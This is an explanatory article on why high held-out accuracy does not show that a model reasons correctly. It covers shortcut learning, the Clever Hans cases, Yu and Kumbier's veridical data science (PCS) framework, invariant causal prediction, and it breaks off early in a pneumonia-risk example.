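# Why high held-out accuracy does not show that a model reasons correctly, and the veridical data science argument

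## What a held-out test measures

A predictive model is a rule that takes some facts about a case and returns a guess about an outcome. The facts might be the pixels of a photograph and the guess "horse", or the facts might be a patient's age and blood pressure and the guess a chance of dying within the month. In machine learning, a computer adjusts the rule until it fits a large collection of past cases with known outcomes. Researchers then usually test the rule on other cases that were not used in the fitting, and the share it gets right is its held-out accuracy. High held-out accuracy does not show that the model has learned what a horse looks like or why some patients die, because a model can predict very well from evidence that nobody meant it to use, or without capturing how the outcome comes about.

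Held-out testing became the standard for good reasons. In the 1960s, AI researchers were promising machine translation and object recognition within months or years. When they failed to deliver, DARPA, the American defence research agency and one of the field's main funders, had trouble telling whether anyone had made progress. In the late 1980s, it responded by setting a concrete task, handing out data for building models, and scoring every entry on data the builders had not seen. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces this history to 2024, when Demis Hassabis and John Jumper won a Nobel Prize for protein-structure models that had beaten all earlier methods in a long-running prediction contest.

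### Training data, test data and two scores

Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 patients. The data scientists shuffle them, train a model on 8,000, and hold out the other 2,000 as test data. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. The test data is kept separate because a flexible enough model can memorise its training cases, including their accidental details, and then do badly on new ones. This is called overfitting, and it shows up in the model's score on the test data but not in its score on the training data. Many projects also set aside a third portion, the validation set, for choosing between candidate models, so that the test set isn't used until the end.

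When researchers have few cases, they can't easily spare some for a separate test set, so they often use cross-validation instead. They divide the data into, say, ten equal parts, fit the model on nine, score it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. They then average the ten scores. Because each round trains on only part of the data, the method typically overestimates the error slightly, as *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) explains. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove for ordinary linear regression that the procedure estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population, which is not quite the error of the model being evaluated. They also find that the usual confidence intervals can be much too narrow, because every case is used for both training and testing.

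Accuracy is the share of correct answers. It can mislead when one outcome is rare. If 5% of patients have a disease, a rule that labels everyone healthy is 95% accurate but misses every sick patient. Medical papers therefore often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Most models produce a graded score before they produce a yes or no. The AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1. The rule that labels everyone healthy also has an AUROC of 0.5, because it scores every patient the same.

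### What the score estimates

Write $P$ for whatever process supplies the cases, $f$ for the model, and $\ell$ for the penalty on a wrong answer (1 for an error and 0 otherwise, if the score is accuracy). The test gives the average penalty over $n$ held-out cases,

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big),$$

and this is an estimate of the expected error, the average the model would reach on an endless supply of new cases from the same process:

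$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big].$$

Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions for a good estimate, which they call the conditions of internal validity. The test data must be independent of the model, the cases must be independent draws from the same distribution, and there must be enough of them. When these conditions hold, one can say how often the model will err on this problem and which of two models errs less. Any larger conclusion needs further assumptions, which somebody has to state and defend.

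The number of test cases needed can be calculated from the acceptable margin of error around the score. Raschka gives the standard formula for this margin, $z \times \text{SE}$, where SE is the standard error and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 95% accuracy on 2,000 cases, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05 / 2000} \approx 0.0049$, so the margin is about one percentage point either way. This margin covers only sampling error, the chance variation in which 2,000 patients end up in the test set. It doesn't account for the possibility that next year's patients, or another hospital's, will be different. Using 20,000 test cases would cut the margin to about 0.3 points but wouldn't reduce that other uncertainty.

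The formula for $R(f)$ also shows why the score cannot reveal how a model works. $R(f)$ depends on the model only through its answers to cases that can be drawn from $P$. Suppose a second model $g$ gives the same answer as $f$ on every such case. Then $R(f) = R(g)$, and the two models get identical scores on any test set drawn from $P$. They can still differ arbitrarily on cases that $P$ never supplies, and further testing on $P$ will not detect the difference.

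Two models can have the same accuracy without agreeing on $P$. *Rashomon Alignment* (2026) describes two classifiers of different types on an artificial two-dimensional dataset. Both score 0.94, yet they agree on only 45% of the space of possible inputs. Each is wrong on 6% of the test cases, and at least one must be wrong wherever they disagree, so they can disagree on at most 12% of the test cases. Most of the inputs on which they disagree must therefore lie in regions where test cases are scarce.

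In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: look at the shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or look at the position. New pictures with the same layout can't show which rule the network learned, because all three rules give the right answer. The network did very well on such pictures but fell to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between position and shape, because it had learned position.

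Geirhos and colleagues call this kind of rule a shortcut. It does well on test data from the training distribution but fails on systematically different data, where the intended rule would have worked. People also use "shortcut" for the feature, here the position, that predicts the label in the available data but is not what the model was meant to use.

### Three meanings of "reasons correctly"

Someone who says that a model reasons correctly may mean that it bases its answers on the evidence its builders intended, such as a star's shape rather than its place in the frame. Which evidence is intended depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of sorting photographs into waterbirds and landbirds, where models often rely on the background. The background is the wrong evidence for that task, though it would be the right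 evidence if the task were to classify the photographs by habitat.

A different claim is about the mechanism, the process in the world that connects the inputs to the outcome, whether or not the inputs cause it. A forecaster who predicts storms from a falling barometer is using the evidence she means to use, and she is often right, but her rule doesn't explain how storms form.

The claim may instead be about intervention, meaning that the model stays right when somebody changes something. Pushing a barometer's needle down changes a forecast based on the reading but not the weather. This sense matters most to anyone who wants to act on a prediction, because acting changes something, and the training data may contain no cases in which anyone made that change.

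A model can have high held-out accuracy and still fail in all three senses, but poor accuracy can rule a model out. The statistician Bin Yu and her colleagues treat prediction as a reality check that a model must pass before anyone interprets it, but they do not take passing as proof of the model's mechanism.

Researchers can intervene on a model's internals as well as on the world, which can help distinguish between explanations that predict the same outputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) recounts an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answers "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas, or it might have stored "Austin" alongside "Dallas", and the answer would be correct either way. The experimenters found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas, suppressed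 it, and put in one for California. The model then answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it does use the state to reach its answer.

### Two hospitals

In an invented example, two hospitals want a model to predict which patients have a certain disease. Half the patients at each hospital have it. The model can use two yes-or-no features. One records whether a cause of the disease is present, and it matches the diagnosis 80% of the time at both hospitals. The other is a ward code. The first hospital sends most suspected cases to one ward, so the code matches the diagnosis 95% of the time there. The second hospital fills beds in order of arrival, so the code matches only 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the two features vary independently.

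At the first hospital, the data scientists fit one model to the causal feature and another to the ward code. On 2,000 held-out patients, the models are about 80% and 95% accurate. The gap is far larger than sampling error, so they pick the ward-code model. At the second hospital, that model is right half the time, while the one they rejected would have been right 80% of the time.

Even when a model has access to both features, the most accurate rule at the first hospital gives the same yes-or-no answers as the ward code alone. The two features give opposite predictions for 23% of patients ($0.95 \times 0.20 + 0.05 \times 0.80$), and the ward code is right in 83% of those cases ($0.19 / 0.23$), so the most accurate rule always matches the ward code's prediction. It ranks patients slightly better than the ward code alone, because the causal feature can still order patients who have the same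 code.

| Model | Accuracy, first hospital | Accuracy, second hospital | AUROC, first hospital | AUROC, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal feature only | 80% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Ward code only | 95% | 50% | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Both, with the best weights for the first hospital | 95% | 50% | 0.98 | 0.65 |

By either score, the model that looks best at the first hospital does worse at the second than the plain causal model. Cross-validation would not have revealed this, because the ward code is just as informative in each of the ten parts. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that validation and test splits often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so accuracy stays high throughout model selection. Training doesn't discourage the shortcut either, because it minimizes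 average error regardless of how the model achieves it. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, models tend to rely more on the spurious feature than on the relevant one when the relevant one is noisier, and here the relevant feature is wrong four times as often as the spurious one.

The data scientists' choice of the model with 95% accuracy is a mistake only if the model has to work at other hospitals or the ward policy might change. A hospital that only wants accurate predictions about its own patients, under a routine that stays the same, does better with that model than with the one at 80%.

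External validation, a test on data from another place, time or source, would have caught the problem. *CheckList for EvaluAtion of Radiomics research (CLEAR)*, a reporting guideline for studies that extract measurements from medical images, reserves the term "external testing" for data from different institutions. *Model Science* (Biecek and Samek, 2025) ranks kinds of evaluation by how demanding they are. Random splits and cross-validation are "optimistic", tests on data from another period or region are a level higher as "realistic", and deliberate searches for inputs that make the model fail rank above both. But an external test still uses some particular distribution. If the second hospital had sorted its patients by ward in the same way, the ward-code model would have passed there too. Real hospitals differ in many ways at once, and which difference matters is rarely obvious beforehand.

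The ward code is a shortcut. Many writers use that term loosely, along with two related ones, confounder and leakage. A confounder is a variable related to both the inputs and the outcome that makes one predict the other without the supposed link between them. For example, age makes grey hair a predictor of heart attacks, though hair colour does not affect the heart. Leakage is information in training or testing that would not be available in real use and that inflates the score. A model for diagnosing patients on arrival has leakage if it receives a billing code that the hospital adds at discharge. The chapter *Evaluating machine learning models and their diagnostic value* warns of a very common form of leakage, in which training data contaminates the test set.

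### Clever Hans and the horse classifier

A horse named Hans is the classic case of getting right answers from the wrong evidence. His owner, a Mr von Osten, exhibited him in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof and seemed able to read, tell the time and name musical notes. He repeatedly passed what we would now call a held-out test, since he did well on questions he had not met before and answered some other people nearly as reliably as he answered his owner.

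The psychologist Oskar Pfungst changed only whether the questioner knew the answer. In *Clever Hans*, he reports that the horse tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner could see it, and in 8% of 49 when nobody present could. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when Pfungst repeated them and the questioners knew the answers.

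That showed that Hans depended on the people around him, but not how. Pfungst next fitted him with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he certainly could not. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort cannot explain the drop. Such a test is easy to get wrong. In an earlier attempt with smaller blinders, nobody could tell in 39 of the 108 trials whether Hans had peeked, and he was right in 72% of those 39. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which made it look as if Hans did not need visual cues.

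The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners made unknowingly when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst tested this explanation by manipulating the cue. When a questioner deliberately held the movement back, the horse failed, and when a questioner made it on purpose, the horse tapped whatever number the questioner chose. More sums like the earlier ones would have added no evidence, because the questioner knew the answer to all of them.

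The best-known machine version also involves horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a deep neural network with an older type of image classifier, a Fisher vector classifier, on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. On the category "horse", the network scored 81.60 out of 100 and the older classifier 80.45 on average precision, a measure that rewards ranking true horse pictures above the rest. The researchers then computed heatmaps showing which pixels had contributed most to each decision. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. On some pictures, the older classifier's heatmaps highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a copyright tag. Few people look through ten thousand photographs one by one, and the tag had gone unnoticed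 for almost a decade.

A heatmap only suggests what a model relies on, so the follow-up experiment is stronger evidence. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures sharply weakened the older classifier's decision but left the network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heatmaps automatically, they found that the older classifier also relied on horses with riders and on wooden show-jumping hurdles. The neural network recognised some aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the edges of the image.

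The same kind of check works on current language models. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave models problems from a graduate economics exam, with and without a red herring that left the problem and its correct answer unchanged. The red herring cut accuracy by about twelve percentage points, but the models still produced complete, coherent derivations for their wrong answers. At least that much of the original accuracy therefore depended on the wording, and the explanations showed no sign of this.

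Finding a shortcut in the data is weaker evidence than finding that a model uses it. *XU-RS* (2026) reports that a language model reached 91.7% test accuracy on artificial diagnostic cases. The diagnostic test named first in each case description always identified the labelled answer, so a model could score well without working out which result belonged to which test. It is unknown whether this model used the shortcut. Always using it would have given 100% accuracy, so the 91.7% score does not settle the question. The researchers decided to stop treating the accuracy as evidence of the intended reasoning because the shortcut was available and the labels favoured one answer without support in the text.

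## The veridical data science argument

Yu and Kumbier (2020) give the fullest statement of the reality-check view in *Veridical data science* ("veridical" means truthful). Their PCS framework is named for its three principles: predictability, computability and stability.

An analyst who draws a conclusion about the world from a model needs some reason to think that the model matches the world. The first test is whether the model predicts accurately. The analyst can reject or revise a model that fails, but a model that passes still needs further scrutiny, because other models will usually have passed too, and some of them will support different conclusions. The analyst then looks for conclusions that the passing models share, and checks whether they hold under other reasonable choices about the data. Those that hold are good candidates for an experiment.

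Computability limits what an analysis can do in practice. There are nearly four million four-way interactions among 100 genes, so a biologist who can't search them all has to restrict the search, and should say how the restriction might affect the answer. Stability checks also take a lot of computation, since they mean running an analysis hundreds of times.

### Where the argument comes from

Yu and Kumbier trace the role of prediction to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. If a theory's prediction fails, something is wrong with the theory or with the assumptions around it, but a successful prediction doesn't distinguish the theory from rivals that implied the same result. Statistics needs a less strict test, because even a correct model of a noisy outcome gets some cases wrong, so someone has to decide how much error is too much.

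They also cite the statistician David Freedman, who argued in 1991 that conclusions from a model are unreliable when nobody has tested its predictions against reality. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, praised Freedman as one of the few published critics of the careless use of models, and described two cultures of data analysis. The data modelling culture assumes that a particular random process, such as a linear regression, produced the data, and then interprets the fitted parameters. The algorithmic culture treats the process as unknown and judges a model by how well it predicts. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the data modelling culture.

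Breiman complained that conclusions drawn from a fitted model concern the model's mechanism, which may not be nature's. He recalled a study of possible sex discrimination in university salaries. A statistician fitted a linear regression with 25 other variables describing academic performance and found that the coefficient for gender was statistically significant. Readers accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination, but Breiman objected that the study had focused on the model rather than the problem. The usual checks of fit were also poor at detecting a wrong model. When he simulated data with seven input variables and a controlled amount of curvature, standard tests did not reject a straight-line model until the curvature was extreme.

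Yu's own contribution before PCS was stability, which Yu (2013), in *Stability*, defines as the robustness of a statistical conclusion to appropriate perturbations of the data or the model. Her main example uses brain scans of people watching film clips. Her group used thousands of visual features to predict the signal in each of 2,088 small cubes of brain tissue. They fitted the predictions with the lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and compared two ways of choosing how many features to keep. Ordinary cross-validation uses only prediction error, while the other method also uses how much the fitted responses change between subsamples of the data.

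The average model shrank from 58.8 features to 24.3, while the average correlation between predicted and measured signals fell only from 0.506 to 0.499. The small loss of accuracy is more informative than the shrinkage, some of which was built in because the new method can never choose a larger model than cross-validation does. Removing more than half of the features barely reduced accuracy, so the larger models' good predictions gave hardly any reason to believe that those features drove the brain's response.

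PCS extends the idea of stability from the fitted model to the whole analysis. *Stability Expanded, in Reality* (Yu, 2020) describes the human judgment calls at every step as the elephant in the room, and gives an example from economics. In 2010, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff concluded that public debt is bad for growth, and many people cited their paper in support of austerity after the financial crisis. Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin later overturned the conclusion by restoring a few omitted data points from New Zealand and correcting coding errors. A confidence interval computed from the original spreadsheet would not have revealed these problems, because the calculation assumes that the spreadsheet is correct.

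### The procedure

The analyst starts by translating the real question into one that data can answer, and chooses a family of models

$$\{h^{(\lambda)} : \lambda \in \Lambda\}.$$

Each $\lambda$ stands for one way of building the model. The family might contain several algorithms, one algorithm with several settings, or repeated runs of a randomized algorithm.

The next step is screening. With $\ell$ as the measure of prediction error, the analyst keeps only the models whose error is below a threshold $\tau$:

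$$\Lambda^* = \{\lambda \in \Lambda : \ell(h^{(\lambda)}, x, y) < \tau\}.$$

Yu and Kumbier suggest setting $\tau$ to a standard the field already accepts, or choosing it to keep either the best $k$ models or all models whose accuracy is close to the best. If the final goal is prediction, the screening should use cross-validation so that the test data stay untouched until the end. For other goals, such as finding important features, the analyst may screen on the held-out data.

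The analyst must also name a stability target, $\mathcal{T}(D, \lambda)$, the result that somebody wants to interpret. It might be a coefficient, a list of selected features or a heatmap. It depends on the dataset $D$ as well as on the model, so the analyst computes it for every surviving model on every dataset in a collection $\mathbf{D}$ of perturbed versions:

$$\{\mathcal{T}(D, \lambda) : D \in \mathbf{D},\ \lambda \in \Lambda^*\}.$$

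A perturbed dataset should be one the analyst could plausibly have had instead. A common choice is a bootstrap sample, made by drawing cases at random from the original data and putting each one back before the next draw. Another is the same raw data cleaned in a different but defensible way.

Finally, the analyst reports how much the target varies. If the target is a single number, the perturbation interval can run from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the computed values. With only one model and only bootstrap samples, this is an ordinary bootstrap confidence interval. When the analyst also varies the model and the data cleaning, the interval shows how much the answer changes across the choices tried, but it has no general guarantee of containing the true value with a stated probability.

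Hypothesis tests in PCS also use perturbation intervals. The analyst generates or selects data that obey the null hypothesis, the claim that there is no effect, and compares the interval from those data with the one from the real data. Yu and Kumbier offer this as an alternative to p-values as small as $10^{-8}$, which depend on the far tail of a distribution that nobody has checked. In simulations with 250 observations and six kinds of data-generating process, their procedure compared favourably with two existing methods at separating real features from irrelevant ones. All the simulations used linear models with few real features, so they are weaker evidence about the complicated analyses for which PCS is meant.

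PCS also requires documentation. Yu and Kumbier ask analysts to publish a notebook of code, plots and prose that covers the original question, the origin of the data, and the cleaning, exploration, modelling and interpretation. In the prose, analysts have to defend their judgment calls, including their choice of perturbations.

### Five models and one surviving effect

Suppose an agronomist has records of several thousand wheat fields and wants to know which features go with a higher yield. She fits eight models and scores them on held-out fields. Their typical errors range from 0.80 to 1.31 tonnes per hectare. She sets the error cutoff $\tau$ at 0.90, and five models pass.

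Her target is the average change in predicted yield when a feature switches from "no" to "yes" and the other recorded features stay the same. Some rainfall readings are missing, so she prepares two cleaned datasets. One leaves out the affected fields, and the other fills in the gaps from the nearest weather station. She draws 100 bootstrap samples from each and refits the five models on all 200 datasets, which gives her 1,000 values per feature. The table shows the median for each model, and its last row shows the perturbation interval for all five together. All figures are in tonnes per hectare.

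| Model | Error | Irrigation | Early sowing | Clay soil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.80 | +0.6 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Linear regression | 0.82 | +0.9 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| Neural network | 0.83 | +1.1 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Lasso | 0.86 | +0.8 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Boosted trees | 0.88 | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Perturbation interval | | +0.6 to +1.1 | −0.1 to +0.5 | −0.1 to +0.4 |

Only irrigation raises the predicted yield in all five models. If the agronomist had fitted only the linear regression, which has the second-lowest error, she would have reported three effects. Under PCS she reports only the effect of irrigation and gives its range. Her data do not support a claim about early sowing or clay soil that is independent of the choice of model, though either may still affect yield.

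### Does better prediction mean a truer model?

Breiman would have put more trust in accuracy itself. He held that higher predictive accuracy goes with more reliable information about the underlying mechanism. He reasoned that nature and a model both turn inputs into an output, so the closer their outputs are for the same inputs, the better the model reproduces the natural process. He advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the reasons afterwards. He thought accurate but opaque methods could reveal more about how inputs relate to outputs than the simple equations statisticians preferred.

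This is a good argument against interpreting a model that predicts badly or that nobody has tested. It is much weaker for choosing between models with similar errors, and Breiman himself provided some of the best evidence for that. With 30 candidate variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a linear regression, and he observed that many of these equations usually have errors within 1% of the lowest. He printed three such equations with almost entirely different variables. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions, which had about equal test error but each gave a different picture of the data. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses agree on the facts but tell very different stories.

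Breiman's remedy was to combine many models. In a study of toxic chemicals, averaging many small regressions improved both accuracy and stability compared with a single one, which supports him to some extent. But averaging cannot remove a shortcut that all the models use, and accuracy does not reveal such a shortcut. At the first of the two hospitals, the ward-code model was more accurate even though it was a worse guide to the mechanism.

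Even without a shortcut, the truer model may predict less well. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, works through the case of a linear regression in which every included variable really does affect the outcome. Estimating a coefficient from limited data adds error to the predictions. If the effect is small, leaving the variable out can do less damage than estimating it badly. Suppose there are $n$ cases, the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, and the variable in question has variance 1, coefficient $\beta$ and correlation $\rho$ with the only other variable. Shmueli's general condition then reduces to this: dropping the variable improves the expected predictions if

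$$\sigma^2 > n\beta^2(1-\rho^2).$$

With 100 cases and $\sigma = 1$, an analyst predicts better by omitting any uncorrelated variable whose true effect is below 0.1. If the omitted variable has a correlation of 0.9 with one kept in the model, the cutoff rises to about 0.23, because the kept variable can supply much of the same information.

This is a problem for screening as well as for Breiman. A strict $\tau$ could throw out the model with the right causes and keep one that lacks some of them. A looser threshold reduces that risk but lets in more poor models. Shmueli treats explanatory power and predictive power as separate dimensions and wants researchers to report both. Ten years before PCS, she too called prediction a "reality check" on theories, and she valued it as a way to compare theories and suggest new ones.

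The statistician Bradley Efron made a similar distinction in 2020 between predicting new cases, estimating the quantities behind them, and attributing an outcome to particular inputs. One estimate can be much more accurate than another yet predict new cases only slightly better. For example, if 25 measurements follow a bell curve with variance 1 around an unknown value, their average estimates that value with an expected squared error of $1/25 = 0.04$. The median has an error of about 0.06, which is more than 50% worse. When each is used to predict a 26th measurement, the expected squared errors are 1.04 and about 1.06, a difference of only 2%, because the new measurement's own variance of 1 is added to both.

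### Causes, stability and invariant prediction

Yu and Kumbier write that, in general, "causality implies predictability and stability over many experimental conditions, but not vice versa." If watering a field makes wheat grow, then knowing which fields get water should help to predict yields, and the relationship should persist from one region to the next. This is true only in general, because an effect can be too small to improve prediction or can occur only under certain conditions. The reverse does not follow, because something that is not a cause can also predict well and consistently. A barometer, for example, predicts storms in every port without causing them.

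For this reason, Yu and Kumbier use PCS to rank hypotheses for experiments, and say it does not replace the experiments. As evidence that the ranking is useful, they report that 80% of the pairwise gene interactions found by one of their methods already had published experimental support.

Stability can support a causal claim under extra assumptions. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, spell out what those assumptions are. Their method needs data from several environments, such as different laboratories, periods or experimental settings. It assumes that some set of variables $S^*$ predicts the outcome $Y$ in the same way in every environment $e$:

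$$Y^e = \mu + X^e\gamma^* + \varepsilon^e,$$

where only the variables in $S^*$ have non-zero coefficients in $\gamma^*$. The noise $\varepsilon^e$ must be independent of those variables and have the same distribution everywhere. The distribution of the variables themselves may change freely. Peters and colleagues prove that the direct causes of $Y$ form such a set in a standard linear causal model, as long as there are no hidden confounders and the environments do not result from interventions on $Y$ itself.

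The procedure goes through every subset of the variables, including the empty one. For each subset it tests whether a single regression fits all the environments, and it discards the subset if the test fails. It then reports only the variables that belong to every surviving subset:

$$\hat{S} = \bigcap_{S \text{ not rejected}} S.$$

If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$, then $P(\hat{S} \subseteq S^*) \geq 1-\alpha$. This is because $S^*$ passes its test with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and whenever it does, the intersection can't contain anything outside $S^*$.

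The same logic works for yes-or-no outcomes, so it can be applied to the two hospitals. In the original example, the disease rate is the same at both hospitals, so the empty set passes and the method returns nothing. Suppose instead that the cause is present in 50% of patients at the first hospital and 70% at the second. The disease rate at the second hospital is then $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 62\%$, so the empty set fails. The ward code also fails, because it is informative at only one of the hospitals, and so does the ward code combined with the cause. With enough patients to detect these differences, only the cause on its own passes, and the method returns it.

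Peters and colleagues give an example from experiments that switched off genes one at a time. The activity of one gene varied more in these experiments than in undisturbed cells, so the empty set failed the test. After they accounted for a second gene's activity, the difference was no longer significant. That makes the second gene a plausible cause, but the method would still return no causes if some other set without that gene also passed.

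This method is stricter about stability than PCS. With data from a single environment, the empty set always satisfies the hypothesis, so the method makes no causal claim, barring an unlikely false rejection. Survival counts in a conclusion's favor only if the environments differ enough to rule out the alternatives.

The causal interpretation also assumes that no environment changes a hidden confounder, which the data may not be able to confirm. For example, suppose air pressure differs between ports, nobody records it directly, and every barometer is accurate. The storm rate differs between ports, so the empty set fails. But the chance of a storm at a given barometer reading is the same everywhere, so the reading passes and the method reports it. The theorem still holds, because the reading meets the mathematical definition of $S^*$, but the step from $S^*$ to "cause" fails. An environment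 in which somebody had tampered with the barometers would have exposed the error.

### Who chooses the perturbations?

One objection to PCS is that its results depend on choices the analyst is free to make. In the wheat example, if the agronomist had set $\tau$ at 0.85 instead of 0.90, the lasso and the boosted trees would have failed the screen. Early sowing raises the predicted yield in all three remaining models, with an interval of about +0.2 to +0.6, so she would have reported it as a stable effect. Both thresholds look reasonable, and an analyst who wanted a second finding could choose the lower one after seeing the results.

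Yu and Kumbier accept that the choices are subjective, but reply that traditional statistics has the same problem in a less visible form. A conventional confidence interval depends on a probability model, and if nobody has justified that model, the interval's precision has little objective meaning. Under PCS, analysts are expected to argue for their perturbations in public so that other researchers can dispute them.

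The reply is right that documenting choices improves on traditional practice, and documentation helps readers who have the time and knowledge to question those choices. But two careful analysts can still choose different perturbations, and documentation cannot show what would happen under perturbations nobody tried. An analyst can at least prevent the kind of selection described above by fixing the threshold and the list of models before looking at the effects.

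Some statisticians have looked for a less subjective standard. *Calibrated inference* (2022) raises the question of what distinguishes a good stability analysis from a bad one, and proposes estimating the size of the perturbation from the data. The resulting confidence intervals account for both sampling error and shifts in the distribution. This works if the shifts are random and symmetric, so the analyst replaces a free choice with an assumption. Some assumption seems unavoidable. *Stability via resampling* (2024), citing Kim and Barber, notes that assessing stability is generally intractable without assumptions about the data.

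### A confounder in every dataset

The other objection is more serious for anyone who wants to learn about causes. If a confounder affects every perturbed dataset in the same way, no stability check will detect its influence.

Suppose that the farmers who can afford irrigation can also afford better seed, and that nobody recorded the seed. Irrigation really adds 0.2 tonnes per hectare and better seed adds 1.0. Farmers use the better seed on 80% of irrigated fields and on 20% of dry ones. A comparison of irrigated and dry fields then shows a difference of

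$$0.2 + 1.0 \times (0.8 - 0.2) = 0.8$$

tonnes per hectare, four times the real effect. Bootstrap samples from thousands of fields will all contain nearly the same proportions of better seed. Filling in the rainfall readings makes no difference to the seed, and no choice of algorithm can adjust for a variable that isn't in the data. The agronomist's interval of +0.6 to +1.1 is entirely positive, and it excludes the true effect of 0.2.

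She needs data in which the link between irrigation and seed is weaker or absent, not more perturbations of the same kind. If a government programme had given every farmer in another region the better seed, the difference there would be only 0.2, and including that region would reveal the instability. She could also record the seed, or irrigate fields chosen at random. PCS allows all of these, and Yu and Kumbier warn that unmeasured confounders can bias estimates of causal effects. But the formal procedure requires none of them, so an analyst who only resamples one dataset can follow every step and still be wrong.

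### The textbook and the 2025 workflow

Yu and Rebecca Barter's 2024 textbook on veridical data science extended the reality check to analyses that have no outcome to predict, according to *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI* (Rewolinski and Yu, 2025). For example, an analyst who sorts patients into groups can ask whether the groups make sense to doctors and whether the same groups appear in held-out data. The textbook also introduced prediction perturbation intervals for numerical outcomes. These give a range for an individual prediction, such as the 5th to the 95th percentile of the screened models' predictions for one patient. The 2020 paper mainly illustrated intervals for quantities that an analyst wants to interpret, such as a coefficient.

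The 2025 paper condenses the workflow into six stages, from formulating the problem to communicating the results. It puts more weight on data cleaning, partly because the cleaning choices of 19 students changed a medical model's error rates about as much as resampling did. It also advises analysts to keep several models that pass the screen and combine their predictions when the application allows it, rather than automatically choosing the model with the best test score. They may prefer one simple model when the user has to understand and apply it quickly, as in an emergency department.

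Rewolinski and Yu compare this to combining good doctors' opinions about a seriously ill patient. The analogy is fair, but doctors who learned the same mistake will agree, and so will models that learned the same shortcut. One perturbation they suggest is replacing one country's health database with another's, which is more likely to expose such a mistake than resampling a single database.

The paper also advises analysts who use generative AI chatbots for background knowledge to ask several systems the same question, reword it to see whether the answer changes, and check the answer against trusted outside sources. Agreement between chatbots is a stability check and has the usual weakness of such checks. Systems trained on similar text may repeat the same error, which only the outside sources can correct.

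## Pneumonia risk and the effect of treatment

In the wheat example, better seed made irrigation look four times as effective as it was, because nobody had recorded the seed. Treatment can distort hospital records in a similar way. Doctors give extra care to the patients they worry about most, and because the care works, the records show few deaths among them. A model trained on those records can predict deaths accurately and still be a dangerous guide to who needs the care.

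The best-known case began in the 1990s at the University of Pittsburgh. Pneumonia had caused more than 900,000 US hospital admissions in 1987, and researchers wanted to identify patients who could safely be treated at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable.

### Eight models and one assumption

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues compared eight models for predicting which patients would die. They had records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 American hospitals, with 46 features per patient, such as age, asthma, blood pressure and X-ray findings. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. About 11% of the patients died.

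The eight models included a logistic regression (a standard statistical model that adds up weighted features), a neural network and a program that learned if-then rules. The researchers used each model to select the patients with the lowest predicted risk, then counted how many of them had died. They did not report AUROCs. When a model selected about 30% of the patients, fewer than 1.5% of those selected had died. The eight models' error rates were all within one percentage point of each other. Reliably distinguishing the logistic regression from the others would have required at least 27,000 test patients, and more than two million for some comparisons.

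Plain accuracy was of little use for this task. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) worked on the rule-learning program using data from the same patients. When they counted all errors equally, the rules were right for 90% of the test patients but labelled almost everyone low risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. When they counted a missed death as 30 times worse than a false alarm, the rules labelled 1,521 patients low risk, of whom 15 died. That death rate met the doctors' target of about 1%, but accuracy was only 45%.

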